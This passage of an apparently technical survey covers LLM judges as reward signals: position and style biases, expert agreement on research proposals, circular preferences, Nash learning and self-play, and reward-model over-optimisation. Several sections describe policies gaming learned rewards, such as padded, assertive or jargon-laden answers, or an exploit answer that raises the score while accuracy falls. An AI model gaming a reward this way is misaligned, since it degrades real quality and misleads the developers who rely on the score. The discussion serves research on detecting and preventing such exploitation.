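The team also tried DPO on pairs of reports, using rubric scores to decide which report was better. Training was unstable and the policy overfitted. Xie and colleagues suspect that small differences in rubric scores often had no real meaning, and that reports differ in so many ways that "better" is hard to define.

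Comparing a policy's answers only with one another avoids the problem of losing every comparison, because some answers in the group must win. But the average win rate in a round robin without ties is then always 50%, however good or bad the answers are. Yang and colleagues therefore could not tell from the training reward whether the policy was still improving, and relied on a separate benchmark. The win rate against a fixed reference does show progress, as long as the reference is neither far better nor far worse than the policy's answers.

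### Style, order and lucky verdicts

Comparing answers side by side makes small differences easier to see, including differences that should not affect the judgment. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), using four open models as judges. They took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the one the judge had ranked lower, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers, but in only 9% when it scored them separately.

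The team also used answers that a program had verified as following a set of formatting instructions equally well. When judges scored these answers separately, they gave the original and the rewritten version the same score 85% to 93% of the time. When they compared the two, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt allowed ties and limited the assessment to formatting.

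This is good evidence that comparing answers amplifies the influence of style, but the flip rates also partly reflect how coarse the scores are. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never flip, but it would be useless for training. Some of the flips on chatbot answers may also have been correct, because OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote answers by other models and may have improved their substance. There was no answer key to check them against.

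The ArenaRL and Tripathi results are consistent if the useful and distracting differences between answers are both small enough that scores miss many of them and comparisons catch more. Which method trains a better policy then depends on how the policy's answers differ. If they differ mainly in how well they handle the traveller's luggage and budget, comparisons should help. If the policy can easily become more assertive, comparisons will reward that more strongly than scores do, and the bias toward assertive answers will grow during training like any other error that depends on an answer's style.

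Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, train models for role-play and have the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order. If the two verdicts conflict, neither answer enters the update. This removes every verdict from a judge that always picks the first answer, but on average only half of those from a judge that picks at random, because its two verdicts agree by chance on half of the pairs.

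Cao and colleagues also counter the preference for long answers by reducing the reward for long winners. They multiply each winner's reward by the length of the shortest winner in the group divided by its own length. If the shortest has 200 words, a winner with 400 gets half the reward. This suits conversation better than research, where a report may be longer because it covers more of the question.

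Even when a judge chooses the right answer, its reasons may be wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared critiques written by judges with critiques written by people. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a smaller judge's. In one example, the judge correctly preferred one account of the French Revolution, but it did so because of the account's structure and missed the historical errors in the other. A judge can easily choose the right one of two answers by luck, whereas a wrong method in mathematics rarely leads to the right number.

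When developers train a judge with reinforcement learning, rewarding every correct verdict also rewards any bad reasoning behind it. Wang and colleagues added a bonus for making the same main points as a human critique. The two judges they trained this way were more accurate than judges trained on verdicts alone.

### How well judges match experts on research proposals

Research ideas are especially hard to evaluate before anyone has tried them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested whether language models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic explains in its summary that because there is no correct answer to check against, the test uses agreement with people instead and looks for cases where people agree with each other.

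Such cases were hard to find. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each prompt. One researcher's scores ranked proposals in the same order as others' scores only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The judgments they then held with strong confidence agreed with those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. The team kept only pairs of proposals with such judgments and a score gap of at least two points, and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, and the team estimated that another expert would agree with their labels 77% of the time.

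The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points, so Fable 5 was only just above chance and the rest were indistinguishable from chance.

Comparing two proposals directly instead of scoring each one separately made little difference here. Fable 5 ranked them as the experts did 58% of the time by scoring and 60% by comparing, a difference of about two pairs. More thinking helped more than changing the format. At its lowest effort setting, the model agreed with the experts only 46% of the time by scoring and 48% by comparing.

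Some of the models' errors were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, agreement rose by 17 points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

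Neither the people nor the models had much time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little for a considered opinion, and that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. Longer study might raise the scores of both the people and the models and change some of the labels.

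If a judge's errors were random, they would only slow training down, as a verifier's random errors do. With two answers per group, the better answer's average advantage would be +0.2 if the judge were right 60% of the time and +0.54 if it were right 77% of the time. But a judge that overvalues proposals for sticking closely to the question makes systematic errors. A policy trained on its verdicts would learn to restate the question in its proposals, and more comparisons or a better tournament would not correct that.

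## Circular preferences and the exploitation of learned scores

A judge comparing three research reports may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scores can match all three preferences, because if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must also score higher than C, yet the judge preferred C to A.

### How circular preferences arise

Suppose the reports rank differently on three criteria:

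| | Accuracy | Coverage | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Report A beats report B on accuracy and clarity, B beats report C on accuracy and coverage, and C beats A on coverage and clarity. A judge who always picks the report that wins on more criteria therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The same happens if three people vote and each ranks the reports by a different one of these criteria. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular, with a vote of two to one in each comparison. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

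The preferences are circular because the judge counts the criteria on which each report wins and ignores the size of each win. If the judge instead scored each report on every criterion and added up the scores, comparing the totals could not produce a circle.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no vote is tied, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle. Bradley–Terry is stricter because it requires the log-odds of one answer beating another to equal the difference between their scores. The log-odds must therefore add up to zero around any loop, a test that *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) sets out. In the example, each winner gets two thirds of the votes, so the log-odds are 0.69 each and add up to 2.08 instead of zero. The best Bradley–Terry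 fit gives all three reports the same score and predicts a 50% chance in every comparison.

Passing the test does not show that the scores measure quality. A consistent preference for concise answers or familiar formats passes too.

### How often they occur

Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the ways to divide voters among the six possible rankings of three answers produce a cycle. They also prove that if people rank answers more or less at random, the chance of at least one cycle rapidly approaches certainty as the number of answers grows. But most triples would still not be circular. With three voters who rank at random, 5.6% of triples are circular, so we would expect about seven circular triples among the 120 that ten answers contain. Real voters also agree more than random ones, so cycles should be rarer among them.

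*Carrot and Stick* (2024) found no cycles in data on people's preferences between kinds of sushi. Bradley–Terry also implies that if A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C by more than either of those margins, but only 69% of the triples met this stricter condition. Some of the failures may be due to sampling noise.

Cycles are easier to find when preferences combine unrelated criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as votes on which language model was better, and found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU. But a subject counted if any three of the six measures produced even one cycle.

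Most of the evidence on language models' answers comes from machine judges. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied answers to general instructions. Tripathi and colleagues used the UltraFeedback dataset, and *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) used long answers to questions. These studies count circular preferences in somewhat different ways.

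| Judge | Study | Inconsistent triples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0–8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9–22.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | Tripathi and colleagues | 7.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Tripathi and colleagues | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% |

A judge that chose at random in each comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was not much more consistent than guessing. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles most often when the three models it compared were about equally good. Both facts suggest that many cycles are noise. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from its finding that removing cycles from preference data improved training and evaluation results.

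*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues instead that a model's choices mix several orderings, each of them consistent. A developer can distinguish this explanation from noise by repeating the same comparisons many times, because only noise averages out. Xu and colleagues found no cycles between models after averaging over all instructions, but that average would also hide real cycles that run in different directions on different instructions.

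Cycles hardly matter for problems with one correct result. If judges always prefer correct answers to wrong ones, no cycle can contain both kinds, because a wrong answer would have to beat a correct one somewhere in it. Cycles can still occur among correct solutions that differ in brevity, clarity and how much checking they include.

### Looking for a policy that no other beats

Instead of scores, a developer can learn the probability that one answer beats another. Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind built *Nash learning from human feedback* on this idea. As *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes it, the developer first fits a preference model, a network that estimates this probability, and then looks for a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies:

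$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that an answer from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. The solution is a policy that wins at least half the time against any opponent.

In the example with three reports, a policy that always writes A loses two thirds of its comparisons to one that always writes C. The solution is to write each report a third of the time. Against an opponent that always writes A, this policy wins half the time when it writes A, a third when it writes B and two thirds when it writes C, so it wins half of its comparisons overall. It also wins half against an opponent that always writes B or always writes C. A policy that wrote A half the time, and B and C a quarter each, would win only 46% of comparisons with an opponent that always wrote C.

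If the margins differ, the shares differ too. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, while B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time. The solution gives C a probability of two thirds and A and B one sixth each. Bradley–Terry would rank A first because its average win rate is highest, but that average is high mostly because A beats B so often, and a good opponent rarely writes B.

A mixture helps little when a user needs one report. Whichever report the policy writes, two thirds of people would have preferred one particular alternative, and asking again may produce a different report. Over many users, the mixture gives each group its favourite some of the time, while a policy fully optimised on scores tends to settle on one answer. To choose a single report, the developer needs more information, such as how much accuracy matters compared with clarity.

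Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the solution is a mixture exactly when no answer beats all the others. If one does, the solution always gives that answer, even if the rest form a cycle.

Nash learning does not recover the size of improvements. In the earlier example, the strategy that earns 1, 1 and 0 on three problems beats each of its two rivals on two of them. Nash learning would therefore choose it, even though one rival earns a higher total, with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8.

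### Training against the policy's own answers

Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) approximates the solution by comparing the policy's answers with each other. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and a preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. Training then changes the logarithm of each answer's probability roughly in proportion to its win rate minus one half, so an answer that wins 70% of the time becomes more likely. The updated policy writes new answers for the next round.

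*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a close relative of SPPO, the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the equilibrium. But developers normally keep only the last policy, which could keep cycling from A to C to B from round to round.

A network that reads answers in pairs needs 28 readings to compare eight answers. Zhang and colleagues' General Preference Model reads each answer once and places it in one or more planes. Within a plane, the preference score between two answers is

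$$s(y_1, y_2) = \ell_1 \ell_2 \sin(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

where $\theta$ is the direction of an answer's position and $\ell$ its distance from the centre. The model adds up the weighted scores from all planes and applies the logistic function to get a probability. Three answers spaced 120° apart on a circle of radius 1 form a cycle. With a weight of 0.8, each beats the next with a probability of two thirds.

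On four datasets that Zhang and colleagues made circular by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness, this model predicted every preference correctly, while Bradley–Terry predicted 50% to 63% of them. The advantage was small on ordinary data. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the average on RewardBench rose from 90.6 to 91.9, but the reasoning score did not improve (96.5 for Bradley–Terry, 94.8 to 96.4 for the new model). We would expect this if correctness decides most reasoning comparisons.

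The model also can't always represent an answer that beats all the others. In a single plane, no answer can beat three others spaced evenly around a circle, because it would have to be less than half a turn ahead of each. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that for any fixed number of planes, there is a cycle whose members cannot all lose to the same answer. They add an ordinary score to the model, which can rank a correct answer above any cycle of wrong ones.

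### How a policy exploits a reward model

A reward model will overrate some answers, and training leads the policy towards them. This is *over-optimisation*: the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature:

| Answer | Share at the start | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Learned reward |
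|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward model looks reliable at the start, because it ranks the two common answers correctly. We can work out what happens next from the penalised RLHF objective, whose best policy multiplies each starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further:

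| $\beta$ | Share of the exploit | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.55 |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

True quality improves while the policy is producing fewer mediocre answers, then falls once it starts producing the exploit. The learned reward rises throughout, so the developer cannot use it to decide when to stop training.

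Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in 2022. They used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, optimised policies against separate learned reward models, and tracked both scores. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning and picking the best of several answers produced different curves, each smooth enough to fit with a formula. The position of the peak depended on the reward model's size and the amount of preference data. Because the stand-in was a model, the experiment could not show how far the policies had moved from what people wanted.

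True quality doesn't always rise and then fall as a model is optimised against a learned score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that overrating every answer equally leaves the ranking unchanged, so the outcome depends on whether the score's errors favour answers that optimisation can reach.

The decline can start early in training. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained with GRPO raised its measured reward from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, 141 answers on a larger set of 320 questions had changed from right to wrong, and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. At step 45, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy was only about 0.007, so a small divergence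 did not mean the policy was safe. The mathematics policy trained only on a process reward model failed in a similar way.

A judge that reasons better is not necessarily harder to exploit, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends regularly checking whether the learned score still correlates with independent judgments of quality. These checks use up fresh labels, but they can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the learned score.

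### Comparisons can be exploited too

A preference model that learns win probabilities can still be exploited. If it wrongly predicts that padded answers beat all others, the solution of the game is to write only padded answers.

Zhang and colleagues' own results suggest something like this. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with their method, using either their preference model or a Bradley–Terry model. Answers averaged 1,959 tokens before training, 3,249 after training with the preference model and 1,969 after training with the Bradley–Terry model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the preference model led to a higher win rate than the Bradley–Terry model (41.5% against 38.6%), but a lower one after correcting for length (39.0% against 40.4%).

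Tone can have a similar effect. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the answers of three low-ranked models to sound more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, while a ranking based on scores given to each answer separately changed less.

### General Preference Reinforcement Learning

Umer and colleagues designed General Preference Reinforcement Learning to make exploitation harder. It uses a General Preference Model with three planes, each serving as a dimension of quality. For each prompt, the policy generates eight answers. An answer's score in each dimension is its average preference score against the other seven. The method then standardises these scores and uses weights to combine them into the advantage for a GRPO update. The weights can depend on the prompt, but the main experiments set them all to 1.

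The method also checks whether one dimension dominates. It calculates each dimension's share of the variation between answers and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the shares have moved from their starting values. If the shares start equal and move to 60%, 20% and 20%, the divergence is 0.15, below the threshold of 0.2. At 80%, 10% and 10% it is 0.46, so the method reduces the weight of the dominant dimension to about 0.45, raises the others to about 1.27 and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

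The method's lead over GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model on AlpacaEval 2.0, 56.5% to 41.9% after three epochs, falls to 48.3% to 40.5% without the correction for length. Removing parts of the method gives some idea of where the gain came from:

| Version | Win rate, corrected for length |
|---|---|
| Full method | 56.5% |
| No monitoring | 52.8% |
| Dimensions standardised together | 52.3% |
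| One dimension | 44.2% |

Using several dimensions made the largest difference. The benefit of monitoring is less certain. Without it, the divergence was only 0.11 at the end of the third epoch, so monitoring would not have triggered a change unless the divergence had briefly crossed 0.2 before then. After two epochs, the run without monitoring had the higher win rate, 55.9% to 54.0%. Differences between runs could explain much of this. The evidence for monitoring is stronger after five epochs, when the divergence without it had reached 0.27 and the win rates were 56.5% with monitoring and 47.8% without.

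These results provide little evidence about reasoning. The starting model was Llama 3 8B, from 2024, and the benchmarks consist mostly of general requests graded by language models. The method also did well in some coding and mathematics categories, but Umer and colleagues did not compare it with training on a verifier's scores. They also tried newer starting models and reached 63.8% with Qwen3-8B, but they report no GRPO result for those models.

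Umer and colleagues also prove that the method can reject a policy that improves one dimension but worsens all the others. The guarantee holds only if the weighted losses add up to more than the gain. With three equally weighted dimensions, an answer that gains 1.5 in one and loses 0.9 in each of the other two gets a lower advantage. If it loses only 0.5 in each, its advantage rises and training reinforces the exploit.

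The condition therefore restates what it means for the total to fall, and any single score computed as the same sum would reject the same answers. Standardising makes the condition easier to meet, but it cannot ensure that an exploit lowers the other dimensions enough. Padding that raises one dimension and leaves the others unchanged would still increase the total, as would a confident false claim that the preference model rates highly in all three.
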